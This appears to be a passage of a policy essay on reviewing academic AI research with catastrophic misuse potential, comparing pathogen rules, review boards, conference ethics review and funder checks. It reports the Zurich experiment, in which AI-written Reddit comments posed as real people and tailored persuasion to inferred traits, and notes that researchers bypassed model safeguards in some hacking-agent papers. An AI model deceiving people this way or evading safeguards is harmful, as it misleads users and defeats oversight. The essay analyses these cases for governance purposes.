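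Stopping research can also be dangerous. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) says the new ban covers work that the country needs to respond to outbreaks. One of its officers told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead. The tuberculosis projects give this complaint some support.

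Defenders can also point out that no enhanced pathogen is known to have escaped and caused an epidemic. The origin of COVID-19 is unresolved, and Epstein finds no definitive evidence that it came from either a market or a laboratory. In 1977 a flu virus that had disappeared in the 1950s returned almost unchanged and spread around the world. Many scientists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Nobody had enhanced it, but the episode makes it hard to argue that research could never start a pandemic.

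A clean record also proves little about very rare events, and scientists disagree widely about how rare a pandemic started by a laboratory would be. In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that a laboratory working for a year on a virulent, transmissible flu virus had between a one in 10,000 and a one in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier replied that the annual chance for the laboratory in Rotterdam was below one in 33 billion. Lipsitch and Inglesby based their estimate on past infections in high-security laboratories, while Fouchier allowed for extra precautions such as special equipment and vaccinated staff.

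The two estimates differ by a factor of at least three million. For a pandemic that killed a million people, Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply an average of 100 to 1,000 deaths for each year of work in one laboratory, and Fouchier's implies almost none. Both sides had taken a position before they calculated. Experts disagreed this much about a physical virus in a known building, so estimates of *p* for a university's AI model deserve even less confidence.

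### How far the comparison with AI goes

A laboratory can study a dangerous virus for years behind filters and locked doors, so biosafety rules concentrate on preventing its escape. A trained AI model is a file, and until a group releases it, the main danger to outsiders comes from theft or from misuse by the group's members. After release, the group's precautions no longer help, so publishing a model's weights is more like publishing the H5N1 papers than working with the virus.

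This difference makes some kinds of AI oversight easier. Reviewers of pathogen research have to guess what a virus will be able to do before it exists, because creating it is itself dangerous. An AI group can usually finish its model, test it in private and then decide whether to publish. A review just before release would come too late for most pathogen research but could work for many AI models, if the tests detect the dangerous abilities.

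The biosecurity board could not find a way to share the bird flu details only with scientists who needed them. A university AI group, by contrast, can keep a model on the university's computers and let approved researchers send it questions without giving them the weights. Those researchers could still pass on dangerous answers, but not the whole model.

Voluntary restraint would be harder in AI. In 2012 a pause by 39 people could cover most of the relevant laboratories. AI has far more groups, and many of them can adapt the same open-weight models. Nobody could gather all the potential competitors, or easily tell whether they had kept a promise to stop.

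Funders would have less power over AI labs than over virologists. Virologists need costly high-security laboratories and usually public grants, so losing federal money is a serious threat. Many AI groups also depend on grants, but a small group could adapt a model without a grant for the project.

The new pathogen policy does not fill the gap that exemptions leave in AI law. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the government will monitor AI in biology but did not ban its use in hazardous projects. Under the policy, purely computational research, including developing models and designing new biological agents on a computer, is not prohibited unless it involves a foreign country or institution of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. The virology group could therefore publish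 its model's weights without review under this policy, and at an accredited New York university it would also be exempt from the state's AI law. If the group asked for federal money to build one of the viruses its model described, it would have to declare the plan and might face a ban. Neither condition would apply to someone who downloaded the model and had no federal funding.

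## What university review boards have done with AI projects

Neither New York's AI law nor the new pathogen policy would stop the virology group from publishing its model, so the remaining check is the group's own university. A university committee can stop a dangerous project only if it sees the project, has the expertise to recognise the danger, has the power to halt the work, and acts before the researchers release anything. Most boards that protect human subjects would never see a project like this. Stanford has created a review that covers some AI projects and has led to changes in a few, but it blocked none in its first year.

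### What an institutional review board may consider

American institutional review boards grew out of scandals in medical research. In the Tuskegee study, which ran from 1932 to 1972, government researchers left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated to see how the disease progressed. A national commission responded with the Belmont Report of 1979, which set out principles for protecting participants. Federal agencies later built these principles into a shared regulation called the Common Rule, which covers federally funded research and which many universities apply more widely. A board has real power within its own field, because researchers whose study needs its approval cannot start collecting data without it.

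That power applies only to research that involves a human subject. The 1981 and 1991 wording, which the National Academies reproduce, defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher obtains either data through "intervention or interaction" or identifiable private information. The current definition is longer but still covers both cases.

A model trained on public data usually fits neither. Researchers who collect web pages don't interact with the people who wrote them, and boards generally don't regard information that anyone can read as private. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, add that the research has to be about a person. If the topic is an algorithm, boards such as Stanford's consider no human subject to be involved. The virology group's data describe viruses, so its case is even clearer. A group that trained a model on identifiable patient records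 would have to go to its board, but the board would mainly examine how the group protected the patients' privacy.

The Common Rule also limits what a board may weigh when it reviews a study. Under section 46.111(a)(2), it "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". The regulation gives effects on public policy as an example. According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, people generally read this sentence as telling boards not to review risks to society. One such risk would be a stranger using a published model to design a pathogen.

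One sensible reason for the limit is that almost any finding could eventually do harm, so a committee free to weigh every consequence could block research it disliked. HHS's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* notes that boards do commonly consider harm to people outside a study, although the regulations barely address it. For example, a board might ask whether participants in a vaccine trial could infect their families. But it can ask such questions only about a study that already falls under its authority.

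Under these rules, if the virology group recruited volunteers to test whether its model helps novices plan dangerous work, it would normally have to submit the trial to the board, because the volunteers are human subjects. It could publish the model without board review, so the existing process delays this kind of misuse test but not the release.

### The flawed Linux patches at Minnesota

A case at the University of Minnesota illustrates how a board handles computing research that could harm outsiders, although it did not involve AI. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu tested whether an attacker could get security flaws into Linux, an open-source operating system that runs much of the internet, by hiding them in small corrections known as patches. They sent Linux's maintainers four patches, three deliberately flawed, without revealing the experiment. None of the flawed patches passed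 the maintainers' review, according to the university's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021). In the university's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), the researchers explained that they had not asked for permission because the maintainers would then have been looking out for the patches.

The university's review board heard about the experiment only after a leading security conference had accepted the paper. According to IEEE S&P (2021), the conference's own account, the researchers tweeted a summary in November 2020, and several people objected that they had experimented on human beings. The conference's chairs asked the researchers to consult their board, which ruled that the study was not human-subjects research and so was outside its jurisdiction. The conference kept the paper. The following April, another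 project by the same group renewed the criticism. The conference then reviewed what the researchers had sent the board and concluded that it gave too little detail about the experiment.

Better information might not have changed the ruling. The conference's committee had all the documents and could not agree on whether the Linux maintainers were human subjects. A different ruling would also have come too late to stop the patches, which had gone out about three months before anyone consulted the board.

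People outside the university eventually forced it to act. The Linux maintainers banned the whole university from contributing, and the computer science department suspended the research on 21 April 2021, the day its leaders learned the details, according to the University of Minnesota's *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021). Five days later, Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper, writing that they had not obtained "appropriate consent and approval".

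Michael Oakes, the university's incoming head of research, had led review boards for 20 years. He told Times Higher Education (*Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting*, 2021) that it was misguided to apply their procedures to computer science experiments, and that departments should oversee the experiments instead. Review boards may be a poor fit, but this department's leaders did not learn the details until eight months after the Linux experiment, and department heads have little authority over professors.

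### The undisclosed AI experiment at Zurich

An ethics committee at the University of Zurich saw a troubling AI project in advance. The researchers wanted to know whether language models could change people's minds on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted comments there without disclosing that an AI had written them.

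Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as people including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the researchers used a second model to guess the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, so that the first model could tailor its argument. A member of the team checked every comment for harmful content.

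The faculty's ethics committee reviewed the plan in April 2024, about seven months before the experiment began, and considered the study exceptionally challenging. The university later told Retraction Watch that the committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full.

The researchers did not tell the forum's users about the experiment while it ran, and they broke the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. The committee could not prevent this. Its decisions are "not legally binding", according to a university spokesperson quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers nevertheless said in their preliminary write-up that the committee had approved the study.

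After the forum's moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It told the moderators that it had no power to block publication, and that doing so would be disproportionate because the study was important and its risks were minimal. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist on Switzerland's national commission on biomedical ethics, says in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that researchers have to inform participants about risks even when those risks are low. The team later decided not to publish. By then, Reddit was preparing legal demands.

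The committee then said it intended to review studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities before experiments on their platforms, according to Swissinfo. Stricter review would have helped little in this case. The committee had already warned the researchers about consent and the platform's rules, the two issues that most angered people afterwards, and neither change would make its advice binding.

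### How Stanford's Ethics and Society Review works

Some institutions, starting with companies, have set up ethics bodies outside the system of institutional review boards. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) dates Microsoft Research's ethics programme to 2013 and Google DeepMind's committee to 2019, and lists them alongside Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, which began in 2020.

Stanford's review depends on control of money. Researchers who win a grant from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, cannot receive it until they have completed the review. Bernstein and colleagues, who founded the scheme, chose grants because most AI research at Stanford goes ahead without any institutional review board, whereas nearly everyone needs funding. The process has five steps:

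1. Along with the proposal, researchers submit a statement of about a page. It describes the project's risks to society, to groups within society and to the wider world, and explains how the design of the research will reduce them.
2. HAI judges the scientific merit of all the proposals and passes on only those it wants to fund.
3. At least two members of a faculty panel read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different background. They rate their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments, and the panel meets to discuss the most worrying cases.
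4. The panel either recommends funding or asks the researchers to respond to its comments, sometimes more than once.
5. HAI receives the panel's recommendation and makes the final decision.

The exchange with researchers takes one to two weeks. Afterwards, the researchers address their commitments again once a year in their grant report.

Early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so the founders required applicants to state what they would do about each risk. Epoch AI made the same distinction when it counted safeguards in biology models.

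### What the review changed

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It sent back all six large-grant proposals and ten of the seed proposals, or 39% of the total, but eventually supported all 41. In 26 of the 35 seed proposals, panelists raised at least one risk that the researchers had not mentioned, so even projects that passed at once often got new criticism.

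Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the leaders of the 35 seed projects, and 23 responded. Of those, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their research (95% confidence interval, 37% to 77%). All were willing to go through review again, although more than a third of those whose proposals had passed at once would do so only if they had to.

In interviews, however, only four of 16 researchers could name something concrete they had changed. One engineering group was considering rebuilding its whole project around privacy. Six others expected the review to shape work they had barely started, and five saw no effect. A few had applied for the grant partly because they liked the idea of the review, so the interviewees may have been unusually receptive to it.

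Part of the benefit came before the panel began its review. One engineer described spending two hours with colleagues "coming up with bad ways of using this technology" because they did not want to seem to have missed something obvious. A medical researcher was less satisfied and complained that the panel had not helped with the hard question of whether a project's benefits outweighed its risks.

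The panel accepted some weak commitments. One team planned sensors to detect stress at work, which employers or governments could use to monitor people. After two rounds of comments and a meeting, the panel settled for a promise to explain the design's privacy features in every paper. Another team was building models to interpret images of the Earth's surface for environmental research. It argued that authoritarian states already had the data to build their own surveillance models, so its work added little risk. The panelists pointed out that this rested on an assumption, but did not require a reply. Academics who adapt open-weight language models can make much the same argument, and it may often be correct, but someone has to check it for each model.

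### Misuse, refusals and catastrophic risk

By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to a submission to the National Science Foundation (Stanford HAI, 2024). Staff classify the risks that come up in each project.

| Risk | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| Bias | 80% |
| Deliberate misuse | 61% |
| Worsening inequality | 60% |
| Loss of privacy | 45% |
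| Errors in the tool or model | 34% |
| Leaving out affected communities | 26% |
| Mistakes by users | 23% |

Catastrophic risk is not among these categories. It could fall under deliberate misuse, but so could a bad employer's use of a stress sensor. The areas of most concern in the submission are generative AI and surveillance. The 61% figure therefore doesn't show how many projects could have led to mass harm.

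At least one project raised a danger of that general kind. Its researchers proposed an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While filling in the statement, with the help of its examples, they realised that someone could use the tool to find and develop poisons. They promised to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it. The panel thought this was too little for a tool so attractive to malicious users and urged them to do more. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and asked the panel for help.

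The panel had no ready answer either. David Magnus, one of its founders, recalls in Stanford HAI's *Managing Risks in AI-Powered Biomedical Research* (2025) that researchers wanted to prevent misuse but "had no idea of what to do". Magnus and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere published a framework for them in November 2024. It lists toxic agents and bioweapons among the possible misuses of AI in drug discovery, recommends measures such as restricting model access, and suggests protocols for halting a project whose risks outweigh its benefits.

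This is the best evidence for the premise about existing review. Researchers with no product to sell found a serious danger before they had built anything, because they had to look for it to complete a form. They then sought more advice than was required. Stanford HAI does not report what became of the tool, so it is unknown whether the review made it safer.

It is also unclear whether the panel has ever stopped a project. If no reasonable precaution is enough, the panel can tell the funder that the benefits do not justify the risks, but the 2024 submission does not report how often it has done so. Few refusals would not mean that the review had failed, because its founders see refusal as a last resort and The Stanford Daily reports that the panel is not meant to decide whether a proposal should get funding. By comparison, the federal reviewers of pathogen research blocked the enhancement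 work in two of the four projects they saw. Until Stanford's panel has opposed an eminent professor's project, nobody can be sure that HAI would withhold the money.

The review also misses most of the university's AI research. In the 2025 seed round, 272 teams applied and 29 won grants, according to Stanford HAI's *Collaborative Coding, Better Scaling, Health Tracking* (2025). Because the panel sees only the proposals that HAI wants to fund, most of the other 243 teams would have received no comments from it, and some of them presumably found money elsewhere. Researchers can also ask for a review, but those who do probably already worry about the risks.

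Stanford HAI still requires an ethics and society review alongside the scientific one, according to its *2026 Seed Grants* (2026). In Stanford University's *Q&A*, Magnus calls extending the process to the rest of a university the biggest challenge, because a process that works for 35 or 40 proposals depends on professors who have time to read them.

### Biosafety committees and computer models

A university's biosafety committee probably includes the people there who best understand the virology group's subject. The guidelines that followed the Asilomar meeting require such a committee at American institutions that receive NIH money for research with engineered genetic material. The committee must have at least five members, two of them from outside the institution. Researchers need its approval before they begin riskier experiments.

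These committees were set up to oversee physical work. The guidelines cover DNA and RNA molecules that someone has made or altered, and the cells, organisms and viruses that contain them. A group that trains a model on published sequences handles none of these. Unless the university has given its committee a wider role, the committee would normally hear of the project only if the group also planned to build one of the viruses.

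The federal government briefly encouraged universities to take on that wider role. The pathogen policy of May 2024 recommended, but did not require, that institutions consider overseeing computational models that could directly enable someone to design a dangerous pathogen or toxin. The president's order of May 2025 superseded that recommendation.

In such a review, members of a biosafety committee can judge whether predicting a certain mutation would help an attacker or only interest specialists, which is difficult for a panel of philosophers and computer scientists. But most members would need help testing what a model can do. They would also need a different approach to containment, because their usual measures, such as better filters and protective clothing, cannot contain a file that anyone can download.

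### How the virology group would fare

Suppose that the virology group's university had all four kinds of committee, each with its usual powers.

| Committee | Would it see the project? | Does it have the expertise? | Could it stop the work? | Would it act before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional review board | No, because the data are not about people | In protecting participants | Only research on human subjects | No |
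| Advisory ethics committee, as at Zurich | Only if the group submitted it | In social science | No | Yes, with advice |
| Ethics and Society Review | Only if a participating funder chose the proposal | Broad, with some guidance on biological misuse | It could advise the funder to withhold the grant | Yes, but before the model exists |
| Biosafety committee | Only if the group planned laboratory work | In pathogens, less so in AI | Only the laboratory work | Probably not |

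The Ethics and Society Review would have had the best chance of catching the problem. If the group had applied for a grant, it would have been asked to consider in its statement what happens when other people build on the work. The panel would very likely have raised misuse, as it did with the toxicity algorithm, and the group would probably have promised to test the model before publishing it.

That promise would become hard to keep a year or so later, with the conference deadline five weeks away and the rival group close behind. The panel would have finished its review before the model existed, and the grant would already have been paid. The next scheduled contact would be the annual report, which might arrive months after the group had put the weights online. UCLA's inspectors left a similar gap in oversight when they did not return to Patrick Harran's laboratory.

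The group might never go before the panel, because it could adapt the model on a few chips of its own without a special grant. If it also left the laboratory work to others, it could publish the adapted model without any of the four committees seeing it.

These committees would probably catch very little of the risk from a model like this one. At a university whose committees have only these usual powers, a review of the finished model before release would therefore duplicate almost none of their work. If the committees did catch the dangerous projects, *r*, the share of the risk that a new review would remove, would be small.

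## Ethics review by conferences and funders

Researchers also depend on organisations outside their university. Conference organisers decide which papers earn the most credit, funders decide which projects to pay for, and computing centres and AI companies control access to the largest machines and models. Any of them could require a group to run a misuse test before granting acceptance, funding or access. Conferences have the best-documented record of ethics review, mainly on privacy, bias and consent. Funders can step in earlier, and AI companies can watch the work as it happens, but neither sees everything that universities do.

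### What authors wrote when NeurIPS asked about harm

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact on society, covering harms as well as benefits. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average statement was 169 words long, and the longest, from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, was 4,337. Around 10% of papers effectively opted out, some with only the words "Not applicable".

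The rules let researchers opt out of writing a statement if their work is very theoretical, and most opt-outs seem reasonable on that basis. A quarter of theory papers opted out, compared with 2% of papers on applications. The rate was 11% for papers with only academic authors and 7% for papers with only company authors, but the company figure represents just eight opt-outs. The statements are therefore weak evidence of whether academics or companies think harder about harm.

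Authors wrote somewhat more about benefits than harms. Ashurst and colleagues also counted words as a rough guide to authors' concerns, and found "privacy" 403 times, "bias" and "biases" 641 times, and "malicious" 113 times. They cite a survey in which just under half of authors had spent less than an hour on their statement. An hour is too short to find out whether a biology model could help an attacker, though it may be plenty for considering the effects of a proof about optimisation.

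NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement after a year, partly because authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. It replaced the statement with a checklist that includes questions about negative effects on society and matters such as reproducibility.

### Ethics flags at NeurIPS

NeurIPS also began using ethics reviewers in 2020. VentureBeat's *AI Weekly NeurIPS 2020 and the hope for change* (2020) reported that reviewers rejected four papers on ethical grounds that year. But according to *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (2022), the conference could not reject a paper solely for ethical reasons in 2020. Both accounts could be right if the four papers also had other weaknesses.

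The process has changed little since 2021. A scientific reviewer can flag a paper that raises an ethical concern. Volunteer ethics reviewers then read the paper and advise the authors and the committee. The figures below come from the organisers' own accounts.

| Year | Papers submitted | Papers flagged | Published outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, main track | 9,122 | 265 | Eight accepted on conditions, one rejected |
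| 2022, both tracks | 10,858 | 474 or 500 | Chairs recommended rejecting four dataset papers or accepting them on conditions |
| 2023, both tracks | 13,321 | 502 | None |

NeurIPS (2023) gave the lower of the two figures for 2022, and *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) gave the higher one.

The only main-track paper rejected on ethical grounds in 2021 needed changes that its authors could not have made in time. All eight papers accepted on conditions eventually appeared. In *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) explain that they wanted to educate authors, not police them. By that standard, the low number of rejections is not a failure, and some authors did improve their papers. But authors who know these figures have little reason to delay a paper for fear of ethics review.

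Whether a paper gets flagged depends heavily on who reads it. In a 2021 experiment, NeurIPS sent each of 882 papers to two separate committees. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Each set flagged about one in seven of the papers the other had flagged. That is more overlap than chance would produce, but a dangerous paper could easily get through.

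Many flags were also mistaken. When two ethics reviewers read a flagged paper, both found no ethical issue about 35% of the time. Some reviewers had flagged papers only because the results were badly presented. Nobody had flagged some papers on surveillance and on retracted datasets, which the organisers found by searching for keywords late in the process.

The problems that ethics reviewers found most often in 2021 included:

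- models that could generate convincing fake text, images or voices
- surveillance by face or voice recognition
- personal data collected without consent
- poor treatment of the people paid to label data
- security weaknesses published before the affected organisation had been warned

In the NeurIPS main track in 2023, the most common ethics concerns were bias, with 122 papers, and privacy, with 91. Another 76 papers raised concerns about inappropriate applications, a category that would probably include a model useful for making weapons. NeurIPS has not published how many of the 76 concerned danger to life.

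### The rules in 2026

NeurIPS's written rules now cover catastrophic misuse. In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) tells authors to consider whether anyone could foreseeably use their technology to "harm, injure or kill people", including through misuse. It also says authors should release a model with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as a code of conduct that users must accept. A code of conduct would hardly stop someone planning an attack, but the rule gives reviewers grounds to object to a dangerous release.

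The reviewers may not recognise a catastrophic risk. In 2021, 92 of the 105 ethics reviewers had expertise in discrimination and bias, and the list of specialisms included nothing on biology or weapons. ICML's 2026 review form, reproduced in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), gives human rights as its example of a harmful application and personal information as its example of a security problem. A reviewer worried about the virology group's model would have to choose one of these categories or "Other". The conference would then need to find a volunteer who understood viruses. NeurIPS (2026) gave its volunteers two weeks in July to review up to five papers each in the main round.

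Ethics reviewers can only advise, but the programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases. The handbook also lets NeurIPS withdraw a published paper or inform the authors' universities. Organisers do use such powers when they want to enforce a rule. In 2025 they rejected 11 papers because an author had been grossly negligent in reviewing other people's work, according to NeurIPS. The same account gives no figures on ethics review.

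### What authors do after a flag

A flag could still be useful if it led authors to change their work. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happened at ICLR, another leading AI conference, which publishes the reviews of rejected papers. Reviewers there flagged 107 papers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026. Nishi and colleagues found 446 flagged papers that had been rejected or withdrawn and later appeared elsewhere, and compared the two versions of each.

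| Change related to the ethical concern | Papers |
|---|---|
| None that they could see | 217 |
| Mainly in the wording | 153 |
| In the methods, the procedures or both | 76 |

The research itself changed in only 17% of the papers, for example through a new safety evaluation, the removal of names or a limit on who could get the data. Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. One author they interviewed compared peer review to a "coin flip".

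The 17% probably understates the effect of ethics review. Some flags will have been mistaken, as at NeurIPS, and an author who ignores a mistaken flag has done nothing wrong. The study also leaves out projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. But some of the 76 groups may have changed their methods for unrelated reasons. Nishi and colleagues interviewed only three authors, too few to establish why the others didn't change their research.

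An author who disagrees with a flag can also submit the paper elsewhere without mentioning it. Nishi and colleagues want conferences to require authors to disclose earlier flags in confidence. NeurIPS tells its reviewers not to look for a paper's previous reviews, since that could reveal who wrote it. The rule makes scientific review fairer, but it can also cause a warning about misuse to be lost when the paper moves to another conference.

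### Security conferences and hacking agents

Computer security researchers have more experience of publishing work that attackers could use. Their leading conferences began setting up ethics committees in 2022, partly in response to the University of Minnesota's Linux experiment. These committees also lack the power to reject papers, according to *Reflection, Education, Consistency* by Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues. But in 2025 one of the conferences, USENIX Security, required papers to include an ethics section. It rejected more than 20% of papers in the first round of submissions, mainly for not having one.

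This shows that a conference can enforce a requirement. But checking that a section exists is much easier than checking that its contents are true. Hantke and colleagues interviewed 20 researchers, some of whom warned that if there were too many rules, authors would have a chatbot write the section.

Research on hacking agents, AI systems that break into computers on their own, is more relevant to catastrophic risk. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) examined 54 papers that introduced such agents. Researchers acknowledged in 57% of the papers that their agent could be misused, but reported a concrete measure against misuse in only 15%. In at least 23 papers, therefore, they acknowledged the danger but reported no such measure.

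The researchers were much more careful about their own laboratories. In 91% of the papers, they described precautions such as running the agent in an isolated system or having a person approve its actions. These precautions don't protect the public once other people have the agent. Half the papers came with the agent's code or its attack instructions, and the researchers reported withholding or restricting the code for security reasons in only 7%.

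Happe and Cito's figures are the closest thing to a count of researchers who saw a danger and did nothing about it, but they do not prove that anyone neglected safety. Researchers may have taken precautions without reporting them, and three groups did contact an AI company about dangerous abilities they had seen. Publishing an attack tool can also help defenders more than attackers. Happe and Cito also did not assess whether any of the agents could cause catastrophic damage.

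Most of the papers predate six security conferences' 2026 ethics rules. All six can now reject a paper that breaks the rules. Only USENIX Security requires every author to describe measures against harm or list the risks that remain, and none of the six asks every author about misuse. Repeating the study in a year or two would show whether the new rules have had any effect.

### Reviews that come after release

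Even a strict, expert ethics reviewer would usually read an AI paper too late to prevent its release. In 2026, NeurIPS ethics reviewers began work two months after the paper deadline. NeurIPS lets authors post a paper online at any time before or during review. If the virology group had posted its paper and its model's weights on the day of the deadline, anyone could have downloaded them for two months before an ethics reviewer could object.

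The editors who received the bird flu papers in 2011 could keep the details secret because the authors had not yet published them. When a paper is already public, NeurIPS can only refuse to present it. Researchers would lose some credit if that happened, so the threat of refusal might make them more careful in advance. But they would have to believe the threat, and the record since 2020 gives them little reason to.

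Conference review also misses work that academics never submit to a conference. Biologists who build AI models often publish in journals instead, and each journal has its own policy on dual-use research.

### What funders ask before they pay

Funders can review a project's ethics before the work starts. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, has one of the most developed systems for this. Applicants complete a table of ethical issues and explain how they would handle any that apply. The European Commission screens the proposals it intends to fund, with help from independent ethics experts, who assess the more serious cases in depth. The experts can clear a proposal, clear it with conditions or refuse clearance. Any conditions become part of the grant contract, and the Commission can later check on the project and end the grant if the researchers have not met them.

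Applicants have to declare whether their project develops or uses AI. The Commission's guidance suggests further questions, such as whether the system could discriminate against people, influence their decisions, harm society or the environment, or form part of a weapon. These questions deal mostly with what a system might do to the people it is used on. A separate section on security covers the danger that outsiders might misuse the results. If the answers in that section are worrying, the Commission can ask security experts from national governments to examine the proposal.

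On paper, the European system passes all four tests for the projects it funds. If the virology group answered the misuse question honestly, experts could make a misuse test a condition of the grant and check that the group had run it before publishing. The review relies heavily on that answer because applicants assess their own projects. The Commission sends its ethics reports to applicants but does not routinely publish them, so outsiders cannot easily tell how often the experts raise concerns about AI misuse.

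The ethics appraisal of EU-funded projects helps put into practice the EU AI Act's recital that exempt research should still follow recognised ethical standards. But the exemption covers all research in the EU, so a group that funds its model in another way is exempt without having to go through the appraisal.

A US law, Section 10343 of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, has a similar aim. It directs the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic computer science, to include "ethical, social, safety, and security considerations" when it judges proposals, according to NSF. The act gave the agency two years to change its instructions to applicants. In August 2024, when the two years were up, the agency asked the public how it should do so, and a federation of biology societies replied by pointing to methods that NIH already used (Seger (2024), *FASEB Responds to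 RFI on Implementing CHIPS and Science Act*).

The agency does not seem to have implemented the requirement since then. It postponed the edition of its applicant guide planned for the 2026 financial year, according to UMBC's *NSF Policy Notice*, and has been amending the 2024 edition with separate notices. In July 2026 it published a draft of a complete replacement. Cobb (2026) lists three executive orders that the draft takes into account, including the one on dangerous pathogen research, but does not mention section 10343.

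Other American agencies also ask little about what happens to AI after they fund it. Lavinda cites a study in which Bateyko and Levy examined more than 40,000 federal funding notices and read more closely the 407 that mentioned AI. They found that agencies encouraged researchers to use or develop AI but rarely used grant conditions to govern what happened to it afterwards.

Private funders set their own conditions. Since 2005, Wellcome, a British charity that funds health research, has had a joint policy on research misuse with two of Britain's public research councils. Applicants must consider whether someone could use their results to cause harm, and reviewers are meant to consider it too. Such a charity may well employ people who understand viruses, and it can refuse to fund a proposal. Like the other funders, though, it has the most influence before the researchers know what their model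 will be able to do.

### Computing time and company models

Universities whose computers are too small can apply for time on larger ones. The US National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that the National Science Foundation has led since January 2024, gives academics computing time and other tools, some donated by companies. Applicants describe their project, the resources they need and how ready their team is to use them. In 2023, the task force that designed the programme recommended an ethics advisory board.

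The pilot is one of ten access programmes whose public terms Lavinda compared. Nine stated who could apply. But between five and seven did not make clear who was liable for how the group used its access, and only three asked for or reported anything about use or results. Lavinda was not looking for questions about misuse, so some programmes may check more than these figures suggest.

Lavinda also followed one award through an American university. A company had given Lavinda's research group a workspace for 25 people, and the university's policy required a review of AI tools, even free ones. Lavinda requested a review but had received only an automatic reply when the study ended 18 days later. The case illustrates how a company and a university can each leave the decision about a project to the other, though one slow reply proves little about universities in general.

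Companies check more carefully when biologists or security researchers want a model to answer questions it would normally refuse. Anthropic runs a verification programme for life scientists, and OpenAI has one for cybersecurity called Trusted Access for Cyber. Applicants to such schemes generally have to show who they are and what kind of work they do before the company relaxes some of its safeguards.

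These schemes make companies the overseers of universities, and the companies are in many ways well placed for the job. They can watch for misuse, close accounts and consult their own specialists in biological and cyber misuse. Conference reviewers and university committees have none of these advantages. The large companies also designed their biological safeguards with mass harm in mind. None of them seems to have reported finding an academic project that posed such a risk, but such projects may be rare, or companies may keep these cases private.

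A company has a conflict of interest when it judges academic research. It gains customers by approving scientists, and it might be tempted to refuse those who study the faults of its own products. A researcher it refuses may have nobody to appeal to. For a New York university that the legislature has exempted from public oversight of its own models, the strictest rules could be a supplier's terms of use, which the supplier can change at any time.

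Researchers can also get around a company's safeguards. In 17% of the papers on hacking agents, the researchers bypassed a model's safeguards, and none of those papers mentioned telling the company how. In another 6%, they chose a model because it refused fewer requests. The virology group would not need to do either, since no company can see what it does with an open-weight model on its own computers.

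## What more oversight would cost research, and which forms would fit

Existing committees, conferences and funders would probably miss the virology group's model, so a new review could remove a large share of the risk. It could still not be worthwhile if it hindered research too much. Rules on dangerous pathogens and human subjects have slowed research and made it more expensive. But part of the measured delay and expense had other causes, and some of the rest came from how officials designed the rules. A review that covered only a few risky kinds of work would have very little effect on most academic AI projects.

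### Legal protection for research

Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom of scientific research. Governments may limit that freedom only by law, and only as far as is necessary and proportionate. A review limited to models that might help someone kill many people would therefore be easier to defend than a review of all AI research.

In the United States, the First Amendment's protection of free speech extends to academic research. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider whether the government could restrict dangerous AI by classifying research as secret, as it does with nuclear weapons research, or by requiring approval before a developer releases a model. They conclude that courts would presume classification unconstitutional unless the government proved a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They think courts would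 probably uphold an approval scheme, partly because its procedures would include legal safeguards for developers.

Mark and Scher also expect the First Amendment to protect a model's algorithms but probably not its weights. They cite a 1990s case in which Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, challenged a rule that required an arms-export licence to publish an encryption program. A district court accepted that the program was speech. In their account, the appeals court did not extend that protection to object code, which instructs a machine rather than a human reader. Weights are similar, since nobody learns much by reading them. But the case set no binding precedent, and no court seems to have decided whether weights are speech.

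Making the virology group wait before uploading its weights would therefore be safer for Congress than stopping it from publishing its paper. Some of the danger would remain, because a skilled reader with the same data could use the paper to rebuild the model.

### Independent critics, small budgets and work that moves away

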